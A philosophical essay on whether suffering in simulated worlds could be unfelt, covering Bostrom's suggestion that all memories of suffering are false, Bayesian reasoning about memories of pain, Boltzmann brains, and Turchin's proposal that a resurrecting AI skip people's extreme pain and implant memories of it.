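# Unfelt suffering in simulated worlds and what it would mean for their moral weight

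## What it would mean for suffering not to be felt

A simulated world is a computer model of an environment and the people or animals who live in it. If its inhabitants can be conscious, whoever runs it bears some responsibility for what they go through and may want to spare them the worst. One way would be to make the world gentler. A much stranger way would be to keep the accidents, the screams and the bad memories and remove only the experience. This raises a question in the philosophy of mind about whether that is possible, and an ethical question about how much good it would do.

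Suppose a woman in a simulated city slips on an icy step and breaks her leg. She cries out, tells the ambulance crew that the pain is unbearable, and the next day tells her sister it was the worst agony of her life. Nobody in the city can observe more than this, and at least four different histories would produce the same behavior.

In the ordinary history, she felt the agony, and her memory is a trace of it. In a case of erased suffering, she also felt it, but the makers deleted the trace during the night. Deletion alone would leave her with a plaster cast and no idea how much the break had hurt, so the makers would also have to write in a substitute before her sister visits. What she tells her sister would then be true, but it would come from the substitute rather than from remembering the pain.

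It may also be that nobody felt anything on the step. A process in the simulation may have registered the fracture and produced the cry and the words without any experience. The agony she recalls would then be an implanted memory, meaning one caused by something other than the remembered experience. Or the makers may not have run her during those hours. They could have taken the results from elsewhere, such as a recording of another accident or a prediction of how a person like her would react, and written the sound of the scream, what the ambulance crew heard, the cast and the memory into the world.

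Supplying only the results of suffering, such as memories of it, is harder than it sounds. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) discusses a simulation that contains a single city and asks where a New Yorker's false memories of a trip to San Francisco would come from. He answers that these would require a detailed model of San Francisco and of the journey through it, because "Even fake memories have to be generated somehow." If the makers could produce a convincing memory of agony only by running the agony itself, they would cause the suffering they were trying to avoid. It is unclear whether that is the only way. Chalmers considers simpler stand-ins, such as advanced language models, and replies that these would also be high-grade simulations, though they would simulate behaviour more than brains.

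### Damage, pain, suffering, report and memory

Telling the histories apart means pulling apart five things that in everyday life nearly always arrive together.

Nerve endings that respond to injury, or whatever does the same job in a simulated leg, detect damage. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) treats damage detection as a different phenomenon from pain and holds that nobody can infer pain from activity in sensory neurons alone. Each can occur without the other. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* include phantom limbs, where people feel pain in a limb that no longer exists, and an injured thigh under anaesthetic, which does not hurt.

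Pain sensation is the felt part, the sharp or dull, mild or severe pain in the woman's shin. Calling it felt means it involves phenomenal consciousness, so there is something it is like for her to be in that state. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán et al., 2026), a survey of theories of consciousness, distinguishes this from access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning, speech and action. A simulated woman could have full access to the fact that her leg is broken, and talk and limp accordingly, without there being anything it is like to be her.

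Suffering is a felt state that is bad for the one who has it. The IASP definition of pain includes unpleasantness, so pain in that sense is already close to suffering, but consciousness alone is not enough. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whose account Chandaria and colleagues summarise, gives four conditions. The system must be conscious, have a felt sense of itself as the one having the experience, be capable of negative states, and be unable to gain distance from those states by recognising them as mere representations. If Metzinger is right, a system that lacks any one of these does not suffer, so its makers could prevent suffering in four ways, only one of which requires removing consciousness.

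Reports of pain include crying out and limping as well as telling an ambulance crew that something hurts. Hilary Putnam imagined "super-Spartans" who feel pain as other people do but have trained themselves never to show it. A good actor can show pain without feeling it. The International Association for the Study of Pain holds that others should respect a person's report of pain, and that an inability to communicate does not rule pain out. That is sound policy in a hospital, where nobody doubts that patients can feel pain. It helps much less with a being whose makers can have it report whatever they choose. Memory is even more open to tampering, since the makers can edit it directly and long after the event.

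| History | Damage detection | Pain sensation | Suffering | Report | Memory the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt and remembered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Left by the experience |
| Felt and erased | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Original deleted, perhaps replaced |
| Never felt, memory implanted | Yes | No | No | Yes | Implanted |
| Never computed, results supplied | No, only a broken leg | No | No | Copied or predicted | Implanted |

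All four histories contain apparent suffering, meaning the behaviour, reports and later memories that normally go with suffering, but only two contain actual suffering. Strictly speaking, "unfelt suffering" is a contradiction, and most people think "unfelt pain" is one too. Saul Kripke gave the best-known reason, which is that being in a state that feels exactly like pain just is being in pain, so there is no gap between how pain seems and how it is. If it hurts on the step, she cannot be wrong about that at the time, but Kripke's argument doesn't guarantee that what she remembers the next morning is accurate.

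### Zombies, substrate independence and functionalism

A zombie behaves like a conscious being but has no phenomenal consciousness. Philosophers usually use the word for an exact physical copy of a human being that has no experience, and they use the idea to attack physicalism, the view that the physical facts settle all the others. A simulated zombie only has to pass for a person, which is a much weaker requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, many physicalists accept that a merely behavioural or functional duplicate of a human might lack experience. But it is unclear whether a zombie that shouts that its leg hurts is lying, mistaken, or saying something that is neither true nor false. Nigel Thomas has argued that any answer creates serious problems for people who believe in zombies.

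A simulated person can feel something only if a computer can support experience. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) assumes that it can. He calls this assumption substrate-independence, the idea that mental states can arise in many kinds of physical material, including silicon, if the material implements the right computational structures and processes. He needs only a modest version, in which copying the computational processes of a human brain in fine detail, such as synapse by synapse, would be enough. He does not assume that a program would be conscious merely because it behaved like a human in every situation. His version therefore leaves open whether one simulated world could contain both people who feel and people who only seem to.

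Much of the support for the assumption comes from functionalism, which holds that a state is a pain because of the role it plays, not what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple version, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, unless a stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. In humans some kind of neural activity plays this role, and in an android something inorganic might. Extending this to software takes a further step, because a functionalist can hold that the role of pain involves hormones and a living body. Computational functionalists take that step by saying that the roles that matter are computational. Chandaria and colleagues point out that this rests on three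 separate claims: that a computer could in principle reproduce the brain's relevant dynamics, that it could do so on hardware someone could build, and that the result would preserve whatever organisation mental states depend on.

Under functionalism, the woman in the simulated city can be in pain. It also follows that the city's makers could not keep the whole role of pain and remove only the feeling, because any state that plays that whole role is pain. They could still make her scream without anyone feeling pain, but something organised differently from pain would have to produce the scream.

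### If computers cannot feel

Many philosophers and scientists reject the assumption. John Searle compared a simulated brain to a simulated stomach, which digests nothing. He thought that consciousness needs the causal powers of neural tissue, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth has developed a related view. Ned Block argues more tentatively that the brain's electrochemical machinery may turn out to be necessary. In humans, consciousness occurs together with both certain functional roles and certain biological mechanisms, and nobody knows which of the two it depends on. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff attribute consciousness to quantum events inside neurons, while Johnjoe McFadden attributes it to the brain's electromagnetic field. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the causal power that a physical system has over itself as a whole, so whether a computer is conscious depends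 on the physical machine and not on the program it runs. Tononi and Koch's *Consciousness* (2014) concludes that digital computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing".

If any of these views is right, every world simulated on ordinary computers is free of felt suffering (or practically free, going by Tononi and Koch's wording). No one would feel the accident on the step, and the makers would not have to choose which moments to spare the woman. For the same reason, she would never enjoy her breakfast. Anyone with a toothache could also be sure, while it lasts, that they are not a program on such a computer.

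The conclusion applies only to ordinary digital computers, and the quantum theories allow for a conscious quantum computer. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a defence of integrated information theory, allows that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if it met the theory's postulates and its physical causal structure were very similar to that of a natural brain. The conclusion also doesn't apply to what Chalmers calls biosims, biological creatures hooked up to a simulation. They have real brains, so a broken leg in the simulated city could hurt them as much as a broken leg outside it.

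Searle's comparison is probably the weakest part of the case. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, agree that simulated water does not make the computer wet, but reply that this settles nothing until someone says what consciousness depends on. If it depends on a particular substance or field, a simulation may well lack that substance or field. If it depends on causal organisation, a machine whose own states act on one another in the right pattern has that organisation, however an observer describes it. This result is conditional, and Kanai and Ma do not claim that any present computer meets the condition. Chalmers gives a similar reply to Peter Godfrey-Smith, who suspects that experience depends on electrical oscillations in living cells. Chalmers argues that the parts of a computer really do affect one another, so the pattern of oscillation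 can exist in the machine as well as in the description of it. He still regards biological views as serious possibilities. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) goes further and argues that no empirical evidence could support the claim that biology is intrinsically special. That would be a good reason to keep the claim out of science, but it would not show that the claim is false.

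In illustrative calculations by Chandaria and colleagues, the probability that today's language models are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how one reads the evidence and which theories one trusts. Simulated people with humanlike brains would be better candidates for consciousness on some of those theories and no better on others. It seems unwise either to take substrate independence for granted or to treat it as refuted.

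### Who counts, and how much

*The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a being as having moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Kant thought that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might lead them to mistreat humans, which is a reason to be kind to a dog, but not for the dog's own sake. Someone who enjoyed watching simulated people scream might have the same kind of reason to stop, even if those simulated people had no moral status.

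Moral weight is how much a being, an experience or a whole world counts in comparison with others. It can vary while status stays the same. Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both hold, on different grounds, that death is very bad for an ordinary adult human and not very bad for most animals. If they are right, the reason to save the human is much stronger than the reason to save a rabbit, but the human's greater loss could explain this even if the two have the same status.

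A being can count morally even when it is not suffering. A patient who feels nothing under general anaesthetic still has every claim against a surgeon who operates without consent. The simulated woman may be in the same position. If she is conscious on ordinary days but felt nothing on the step, whoever arranged the accident still harmed her, though not by causing her agony at that moment. They took away the use of her leg for some weeks and gave her a false belief about her own life, and if she shudders when she thinks back to the step, she feels the shudder.

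If she has instead been a zombie all her life, then on views that make consciousness a condition of moral status, her makers cannot wrong her at any time, and neither her laughter nor her scream has moral weight. Some philosophers ground moral status in other things, such as having a stake in one's own continued existence, and on such a view she might count.

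## Bostrom's suggestion that all memories of suffering are false

Near the end of his 2003 paper arguing that we may be living in a simulation, Bostrom devotes three sentences to the possibility that there is no suffering and that all memories of it are false. Without the simulation argument, there would be little reason to discuss this possibility.

Bostrom's simulation argument starts with a rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second. He calculates that an ancestor-simulation, which reproduces the whole mental history of humankind, would need at most about 10³⁶ operations, so one such computer could run a million of them every second. Let s be the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive long enough to build such machines, w the fraction of the survivors that want to run ancestor-simulations, and N the average number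 that each of those civilisations runs. The fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is then swN / (swN + 1). If one civilisation in a hundred survives, one survivor in a hundred wants to run simulations, and each of those runs a million, the fraction is 100/101, or about 99%. Since N could be enormous, at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilisations survive that long, almost none of the survivors want to run ancestor-simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. Bostrom does not claim to know which of these is true. He adds a principle of indifference, by which someone who knows that a fraction x of such people live in simulations, and who has no evidence about her own case, should have a confidence of x that she lives in one too.

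Bostrom first mentions shadow-people, whom the makers of a simulation run only in enough detail to convince everyone else. He then suggests that the makers might skip parts of the mental lives of people they simulate in full, and give them false memories of what they would typically have experienced in the gap. This leads him to a "farfetched" solution to the problem of evil, the difficulty of reconciling a good and powerful creator with a world full of suffering. The solution is that the world contains no suffering and "all memories of suffering are illusions". He adds that a person can take this seriously only while not suffering.

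The main text of Bostrom's 2001 draft does not contain this passage, but it does contain most of the ideas behind it. In the draft, Bostrom compares the makers of a simulation to gods, and the director can edit the brains of people who have noticed an error, though only to hide the mistake.

The skipping hypothesis is that whenever someone is about to suffer, the simulation's makers skip the interval and implant a memory of it. This is a much stronger claim than that they skip some intervals of a life. Bostrom's solution to the problem of evil needs the stronger claim, because a single felt toothache would bring the problem back, though on a smaller scale.

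### What a memory of pain can show

The woman who broke her leg on the icy step wakes up the next morning and remembers agony. To find out what this memory tells her about skipping, she can use Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, in its odds form:

odds of skipping after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if skipping is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

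The term in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If an implanted memory and a felt pain leave the same trace, she was equally likely to wake up with this memory either way, and the ratio is 1. If she put the odds of skipping at one in a thousand before, she should keep them there now. The vividness of the memory doesn't change the odds, since a good implant would be just as vivid. The plaster cast, the ambulance crew's notes and her sister's account of the phone call don't change them either, because she would have all of these in both cases.

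Her memory is still excellent evidence that she broke her leg yesterday and did not spend the day at the office, but it does not help her tell whether she felt the agony or the makers skipped it. If she initially thought the chance of skipping was one in a million, she should therefore remain almost certain that she suffered.

Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, call a hypothesis data-independent if no data could confirm or refute it, and point out that all reasoning about such a hypothesis is reasoning about prior probabilities. If implanted memories are perfect, the skipping hypothesis is data-independent with respect to memories. If instead half of all implanted memories had a detectable flaw, compared with one in a hundred genuine memories, a flawless memory would cut the odds of skipping roughly in half. But simulators who can write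 memories can presumably also correct them. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, expects simulators to be able to edit the brain of anyone who has seen something suspicious.

So the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior, which is hard to set. Harris writes in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom has put the chance that we live in a simulation at around 20% and Chalmers at around 25%, although Bostrom now prefers to speak of a "substantial probability" without a number. Harris thinks the chance is lower, because a civilisation that might itself be simulated would probably not run simulations of its own. It would have reason to fear that they would overload the computer it depends on, or lead that computer's owners to switch it off.

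Even if there is a 20% chance that we are in a simulation, only some simulators would skip suffering. If one simulation in a hundred skipped it, the prior probability that we are in such a simulation would be 0.2%, but the one in a hundred is invented. Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, asks what entitles anyone to a view about the simulators' aims before looking at the evidence, or even to the view that simulators exist, since a computer in the outer world might have formed by chance. Kindness alone would not explain skipping very well, because kind simulators could have prevented a fall on an icy step by removing the ice. They would need another reason to keep the fall, such as wanting to reproduce a history in which it happened.

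### Pain now, and no pain now

The skipping hypothesis gives zero probability to anyone being in agony now, so a person who is in agony, rather than just remembering it, can reject the hypothesis outright, however likely it seemed before.

She cannot rely on this proof later, though. Ten minutes after the pain stops, she remembers being in agony and realising that the skipping hypothesis was therefore false, but both memories could have been implanted. The same problem arises while the pain lasts. A man an hour into a migraine knows that his head hurts, but his only evidence that it has hurt for an hour is his memory.

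Present pain also refutes only the claim that nobody ever suffers. If a simulation's makers skipped 90% of painful moments at random, a person in pain could be living through one of the remaining 10%. Her pain is about one-tenth as likely if they did this as it is if they skipped nothing, so it is evidence against this version but doesn't rule it out.

If being in pain is evidence against skipping, not being in pain must be evidence for it, though extremely weak evidence. If intense pain fills 0.1% of the moments in an ordinary life, the chance that a given moment is free of it is 0.999 in an ordinary world and 1 in a world whose makers skip all intense pain. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.999, or about 1.001, so someone who gave the skipping hypothesis a 1% chance should raise it to 1.001%.

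| Evidence | Probability if all intense pain is skipped | Probability in an ordinary world | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memory of intense pain | The same | The same | 1 |
| Intense pain now | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| No intense pain now | 1 | 0.999 | About 1.001 |
| Someone else screaming now | The same | The same | 1 |

The factor of 1.001 doesn't compound over time, because a person only ever observes the present moment. She has to remember the rest, and she remembers the same mixture of good and bad moments whether or not the makers skipped the bad ones. A thousand independent observations of pain-free moments would multiply the odds by about 2.7, but she has only one such observation to use, that of the present moment.

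The factor depends on how much pain there is to skip. If intense pain fills a fraction p of someone's moments, a moment without it multiplies the odds that the makers have been skipping the painful ones by 1/(1 − p). For a patient who remembers being in severe pain half the time, an hour of relief would double those odds. If they were one in a thousand to begin with, they would still be only two in a thousand.

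Even 1.001 may be too high. That figure comes from treating the present moment as a random draw from all the moments someone experiences, and a skipped life would have only 999 of those for every 1,000 in an ordinary life. Some philosophers accept the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, shows how this assumption can cancel an update from treating oneself as a typical observer. Applied to moments of experience, it would multiply the odds of skipping by 0.999, exactly cancelling the 1.001. Carroll doesn't accept the assumption, partly because it would let people rule out small universes without looking at them. Whether the assumption is right hardly matters for skipping, because the update is either negligible or zero.

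### Other people who seem to be in pain

A passer-by who feels fine sees the woman screaming on the step. She would scream whether or not the makers had skipped her agony, so her screams have a likelihood ratio of 1, just like the memory she will have the next day. If she is in agony, she has conclusive evidence against the skipping hypothesis, but she can't share it with the passer-by, because she would say "It really does hurt" in either case.

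If everyone spent 0.1% of their time in intense pain, about eight million of the world's eight billion people would be in intense pain right now. Each of them could know that the skipping hypothesis was false but couldn't prove it to anyone else.

The passer-by therefore has only his prior probability that her pain is being skipped to go on, and unless it is very high, it gives him almost no reason to walk on. If he gives skipping a 1% chance, he should expect 99% as much suffering on the step as he otherwise would. Even if he were 99% sure of skipping, there would still be a 1% chance that she is in agony, and calling an ambulance takes him a minute. An earlier ambulance could also help her if the makers are skipping her pain. If they start running her again once the pain has stopped, an ambulance that arrives ten minutes sooner gives her ten more minutes of experienced life.

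Schwitzgebel (2014) defends about this level of doubt in *1% Skepticism*. He thinks it is reasonable to give a probability of roughly 1% to some radically sceptical scenario being true, and he asks what that should change in practice. It should change very little for the passer-by. When asked what people should do if they live in a simulation, Bostrom recommends that they brush their teeth, get enough sleep, and be kind to other people and animals.

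### Russell's five-minute world

Bertrand Russell described a more sweeping version in 1921. He pointed out that the world could have begun five minutes ago, exactly as it then was, with a population that remembered a past that had never happened. A memory exists now, and it is logically possible that the event it seems to record never took place. Russell used the hypothesis to show that remembering consists entirely of things happening in the present. He did not think that anyone should believe it, and he considered it, like other sceptical hypotheses, tenable but uninteresting.

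Russell's hypothesis that the world is five minutes old removes the whole past, pleasant and unpleasant. If it is true, nobody felt the plagues or the wars, and every memory of pain from more than five minutes ago is false. It leaves the present as it is, so a woman who is in labour now is still in pain. Bostrom's suggestion removes only suffering, but it removes present suffering as well as past, which is why a toothache can refute it and not Russell's hypothesis. Bostrom also proposes who might have produced the false memories and how, which Russell did not. That could justify giving Bostrom's suggestion a higher prior.

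Norman Malcolm argued that Russell's story does not describe a logical possibility, and James Cornman replied that it does. *On remembering an unreal past* (1966) examines both arguments and sides against Russell, on the grounds that there cannot be both apparent memories and records of events that never happened. This objection would probably do less damage to Bostrom's suggestion, because in his version the leg really breaks, at least in the simulation, and the hospital's records of the fracture are accurate. Only the feeling is missing, and the hospital's only record of that is what the patient said.

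### Whether the idea undermines itself

Anyone who takes the skipping hypothesis more seriously than Russell's probably does so because of the simulation argument. That argument relies on facts about physics and computers, which people know from memory or from books whose authors relied on their own memories. Someone who decides that her memories may be fabricated therefore seems to lose the evidence that made her suspect this.

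Physicists have worked through this problem in detail for Boltzmann brains. A Boltzmann brain forms by chance out of randomly moving matter and exists for a moment, with a complete set of memories of a life it never had. In some cosmological models, such brains vastly outnumber people with ordinary histories, so anyone who accepts such a model should apparently conclude that they are one. Carroll replies that a person who accepted this would also have to accept that their knowledge of physics, including the model, had probably formed in their head by chance. He calls such models cognitively unstable, because nobody can believe one and also have good reason to believe it. He proposes giving them a prior probability of zero, or very close to it. He admits that his argument is not evidence against them, and that we might be chance fluctuations with false memories.

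Rovelli and Wolpert's version of the objection is that if our records of the past are reliable, we are not Boltzmann brains, and if they aren't, we have no grounds for believing the laws of physics from which the argument starts. They acknowledge that this defeats the argument for the Boltzmann brain hypothesis without showing that the hypothesis is false. Page, in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017), finds it disturbing to need a special rule against unstable theories and argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning already gives them a very low probability. Wallace, in *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics* (2022), also uses Bayesian reasoning and concludes that the apparent evidence for such theories doesn't support them.

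The skipping hypothesis is in a better position than the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, because a Boltzmann brain's memories have no connection to anything outside it, whereas the makers in Bostrom's scenario supply memories of what a person would typically have experienced. Suppose they skipped a miserable month in which a student would have learned electromagnetism. They would still have to give her a working knowledge of the subject, or she would fail her exam, so she can trust the equations she remembers even if she doubts that she felt the misery.

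The weak point is that she doubts only her memories of suffering. She has no evidence that the makers would skip misery but leave boredom in, or that they would never fake a physics lecture. Her only basis for singling out painful memories is a guess about the makers' motives, and Rovelli and Wolpert warn that doubting selectively leads to shaky conclusions.

In *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, Birch (2012) raises a problem that would remain even if a person's memories were perfect. Bostrom's argument requires us to have good evidence about how powerful computers can become but none about whether we are simulated, because the principle of indifference applies only when we lack such evidence. Yet a person's evidence that she has two physical hands seems at least as good as her evidence about computers the size of planets. If she trusts both, she should think it very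 unlikely that she is simulated, and if she trusts neither, she has no reason to think that anyone could run huge numbers of simulations. The physics outside a simulation might be quite unlike the physics inside it, and simulating just her might take a computer as big as a galaxy. Her simulators could make her believe in powerful computers without having any themselves, by giving her the experience of reading about them.

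Birch allows that this selective doubt would make sense in one situation. Someone who knew that a simulated person and a physical person had exactly the same experiences could wonder which of the two they were and still trust their beliefs about physics, since both people would hold the same beliefs and the physical person's would be based on accurate observation. But nobody has reason to think they are in this situation.

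Bostrom answers the general charge by saying that his conclusion holds whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are not, our evidence about computers is sound and the argument works. If we are, the last of his three possibilities is true. This reply works if the last possibility is that we live in a simulation, as the FAQ words it. In the 2003 paper, however, the last possibility is that nearly everyone with our kind of experiences lives in a simulation. That would not follow from our being in one, because makers with weak computers might have simulated only us.

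Birch considers a similar reply and compares it to a genetic test. Someone hears that 60% of people carry a certain gene, and that only non-carriers can rely on that figure. Birch doubts that she should then be at least 60% confident that she carries the gene. But it seems she should be. If the figure is right, indifference gives her 60%, and if it is wrong, she must be a carrier, so her overall confidence should be at least 60% however likely she thinks each case is. Birch's doubt can be justified only if indifference fails when the figure is right. Perhaps it does, since a correct figure is itself a sign that she is not a carrier. In the same way, an accurate picture of physics would be some evidence that we are not simulated. How strong this evidence is depends on how often simulators copy their own physics. Those who want to study their ancestors presumably would, and others might not.

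Schwarz would drop the principle of indifference. The reasoning that leads him to conclude he is a simulated person would also lead him to conclude he is a Boltzmann brain. The physics behind that second conclusion includes the fact that he lives on a planet, which no Boltzmann brain does. Crawford uses the same parallel against Bostrom in *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument* (2013). Schwarz concedes, however, that belief in a simulation need not be unstable. If Chalmers is right that simulated people have mostly true beliefs about their tables and trees, they could learn from sound evidence that most people like them are simulated. Thomas still defends the simulation argument in *Simulation Expectation*, where he argues that he is much more likely to be a simulated person than not.

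If the critics are right, little distinguishes the skipping hypothesis from Russell's five-minute world, and it deserves about as much attention as Russell's does. Even if Bostrom is right, its probability is only a fraction of the probability that we live in a simulation. That fraction depends on what the simulation's makers want, which we can't infer from the simulation argument.

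## A proposal to switch off consciousness during extreme suffering

Bostrom's suggestion works only if a simulation's makers have some reason to keep an accident while removing the pain. Alexey Turchin, who works on digital immortality at the Foundation Science for Life Extension, gives one in *You Only Live Twice* (2019). He wants a future AI to bring back the dead by re-running human history in a computer. The AI would have to keep the wars and accidents because they helped make people who they were, but it would switch off people's experience during the worst of them. Turchin later defended the idea against a persistent critic in an online discussion of the simulation argument, describing it as temporarily turning people into zombies.

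### Re-running history to bring back the dead

The AI would first collect surviving traces of the past, such as DNA in old graves, books, videos and brain scans. It would then simulate history from known starting conditions, steer it towards recorded events, such as Homer writing the *Iliad*, and fill the gaps partly at random. Whenever someone in the simulation died, the AI would save the state of their mind and move it to a second simulation, an afterlife that might at first match the person's religious expectations. Turchin thinks it is more efficient to simulate everyone at once than to reconstruct people one by one, because each life contains parts of many others. For example, evidence that a town once had a tower is also evidence about the mind of everyone who lived there.

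Repeating history in a simulation would also repeat its suffering. Jacob Cannell's 2012 post *Resurrection through simulation*, which outlined the idea earlier, argues that very few people would rather not exist than suffer as they do. Turchin proposes that the AI skip moments of unbearable suffering and produce only their results. This would spare people who burned to death from burning again in the simulation, but it would not undo their original suffering.

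### How the switch would work

Turchin does not fully describe the procedure, but his remarks in the paper and the discussion imply five steps. Suppose a woman survived a kitchen fire with severe burns, and the AI is re-running her life.

1. The AI foresees that the fire will cause her more pain than a set threshold allows.
2. It switches off her experience, while her body goes on struggling through the kitchen.
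3. It generates her screams and what she tells the ambulance crew, or copies them from a record of what she or a similar woman once said.
4. It works out what someone who had been through this would remember and how it would have changed her, and writes the results into her mind.
5. When the pain has fallen below the threshold, it switches her experience back on.

Her experience would go straight from the sight of flames to a hospital bed, but she would remember everything in between, so she would not notice a gap.

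If the AI waited until the pain crossed the threshold, she would feel it rise to that point. To act sooner, the AI has to predict how bad the pain will be, which is difficult and depends on how it defines "unbearable". Turchin's *Back to the Future* defines unbearable pain as a combination of intensity, duration and expected endlessness that would make suicide a rational choice. Whether she would expect the pain to go on forever depends on what she would be thinking while she burned, and computing those thoughts comes close to computing the suffering the AI is trying to avoid. A cruder test, such as the area of skin burned, would be safer to compute but would misjudge some people.

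Writing the memory raises a similar worry. In *A simulacrum of revenge*, a djinn simulating a human to make it suffer wonders whether computing a single moment in which the human remembers suffering would be enough. If it would, switching the woman's consciousness back on might cause a little of the suffering the AI had just skipped.

### Objections and replies

The critic's most direct objection was that reports of unbearable pain are common. Endometriosis affects about 10% of women, and some women with the condition have written online that the pain made them want to die. Prisoners of war have described torture. The critic argued that if an AI had been removing these people's consciousness, they would have blacked out when the pain became too much, come round when it was over, and had nothing to report.

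Turchin replied that an unconscious woman could still send the messages. Language models already write convincingly about pain, and the AI could paste in messages from the original history. This seems right, but it means that other people's testimony is no more evidence against this proposal than against Bostrom's. Turchin accepts that a person in extreme pain should become much less confident of being in such a simulation, and adds that he has never been in pain that bad in his long life.

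The critic also asked why the AI would skip only extreme pain, when a broken arm or dental work without anaesthetic is terrible enough. Turchin answered that people overestimate how bad moderate suffering is, though he allowed that this may vary from person to person. This answer is weak because the AI would have to share his unusual opinion. Turchin's paper gives a better answer by setting the threshold at something like dying in flames. Most people never experience that, so skipping it would leave most people's identities intact. On this account, moderate pain may be as bad as it seems, but removing it would change too many people too much.

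The threshold is unclear. The same paper uses a night of toothache as an example of something the AI might skip, while *Back to the Future* uses it as an example of pain that would not justify suicide. If the threshold is pain as severe as dying in flames, the woman on the icy step would feel her leg break. Turchin's proposal would then fall far short of the world without suffering that Bostrom imagined, and ordinary pain would not be evidence against it.

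The critic thought that a friendly AI should not leave billions of people with false beliefs about their own lives, and that it could tell them the truth and let them choose whether to leave. Turchin replied that, in his model, nobody can come back without first reliving their life. He then admitted that this might not be true, because language models can already produce good models of past people without re-running their lives. That is a large concession, since if a model built from someone's letters and videos is good enough, the AI has no reason to simulate the fire or the appearance of agony in it. Otherwise the AI needs the re-run for accuracy, and any shortcut it takes during the fire makes the re-run less accurate.

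The last objection was that the AI could resurrect people straight into a happy world, or create new happy people instead. Turchin said that this was in effect an argument against having children, since any child might suffer. The critic replied that choosing to have a healthy child over one with a chronic disease is not an argument against having children. Turchin's stronger reply to the suggestion of creating new people is that society looks after its sick and disabled members even where it would be cheaper to replace them. People have bonds with particular parents, spouses and friends, and each person brought back would want their own parents and friends back too. These bonds are a reason to resurrect the same people, but they don't explain why those people should have to go through the bad parts of their lives again, unless there is no other way to recreate them accurately.

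The critic also argued that an AI with the resources to re-run the lives of some 110 billion dead people would probably have plenty left over for blissful simulations, which need fewer resources. Most simulated people would then live in bliss, so anyone who doesn't should doubt that a friendly AI is simulating them. Turchin appealed to the doomsday argument, which holds that we should not expect a future with vastly more people than have lived so far. The critic pointed out that if the AI never creates many happy people, that is a further reason to doubt the whole scenario.

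Turchin's own promises raise a similar problem. He suggests giving people 100 years of bliss for every moment of pain. Even someone who relived an 80-year life and then spent 8,000 years in the afterlife would spend about 1% of her time in the relived part. If she should treat the present as a random draw from all the moments she experiences, finding herself in an ordinary life is about 100 times less likely in Turchin's simulation than in an unsimulated world. The self-indication assumption would cancel this factor too, but whether the assumption is right matters much more here than it does for pain-free moments.

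### The poll

Turchin ran a Twitter poll to show that people would want to create simulations with conscious inhabitants. He asked who should live in a simulation that the voter had created and completely owned. The poll had 11 votes and six days left to run when he quoted the results.

| Option | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious beings | 18.2% | 2 |
| Conscious beings who cannot suffer above some level | 72.7% | 8 |
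| Non-player characters, who would have no experience | 0% | 0 |
| Would not create a simulation | 9.1% | 1 |

Eight of the 11 voters chose a cap on suffering. Even with a random sample, that result would be compatible with true support of anywhere from about 39% to 94%, and this sample was not random. As the critic noted, Turchin's followers are mostly people interested in futurism and AI. The poll also left out Turchin's own proposal, a world in which people lose consciousness during agony and later remember having felt it, so the eight may simply have wanted less pain. The critic took the result to mean that most people would prefer a world without suffering to one like ours, but the option they chose would leave all suffering below the cap in place.

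### Could the feeling vanish while everything else stays the same?

The simplest version of the switch would leave every process in the burning woman's simulated brain unchanged and remove only the experience. Chalmers gave two arguments against this kind of possibility in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the pain of a burn.

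Chalmers's fading qualia argument starts by supposing that a silicon copy of a person's brain, with the same functional organisation, would feel nothing. If the person's neurons were replaced one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, her experience would then be gone by the end. Either it would disappear all at once, so that a single neuron made the difference between a full inner life and none, or it would fade. If it faded, she would at some point see a faint pink and sincerely say that it was bright red. She would still be conscious, with her reasoning and attention intact, yet she would be badly mistaken about what she was experiencing. Chalmers finds both outcomes so implausible that he rejects the starting assumption.

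The dancing qualia argument deals with copies that have different experiences from the original. Suppose a person has a spare silicon circuit that does the same job as part of her brain but makes her see blue where the original makes her see red. If someone flipped a switch back and forth between them, her experience would dance between red and blue. She wouldn't notice, because noticing would change how her brain functions, and by hypothesis its functional organisation stays the same. In Turchin's case, the switch would turn the woman's agony off and on every second for an hour while she said that it never let up. She would be conscious for half of that time and wrong about the other half, without any lapse of memory or attention.

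Both arguments rely on the judgment that a rational person could not be so wrong about her own experience. Someone can reject that judgment, so neither argument is a proof. Chalmers also thinks zombies are logically possible, but he claims that the laws of nature in our world tie experience to functional organisation, so a simulation organised like a brain in agony would be in agony. Functionalists reach the same conclusion directly from their definition of pain.

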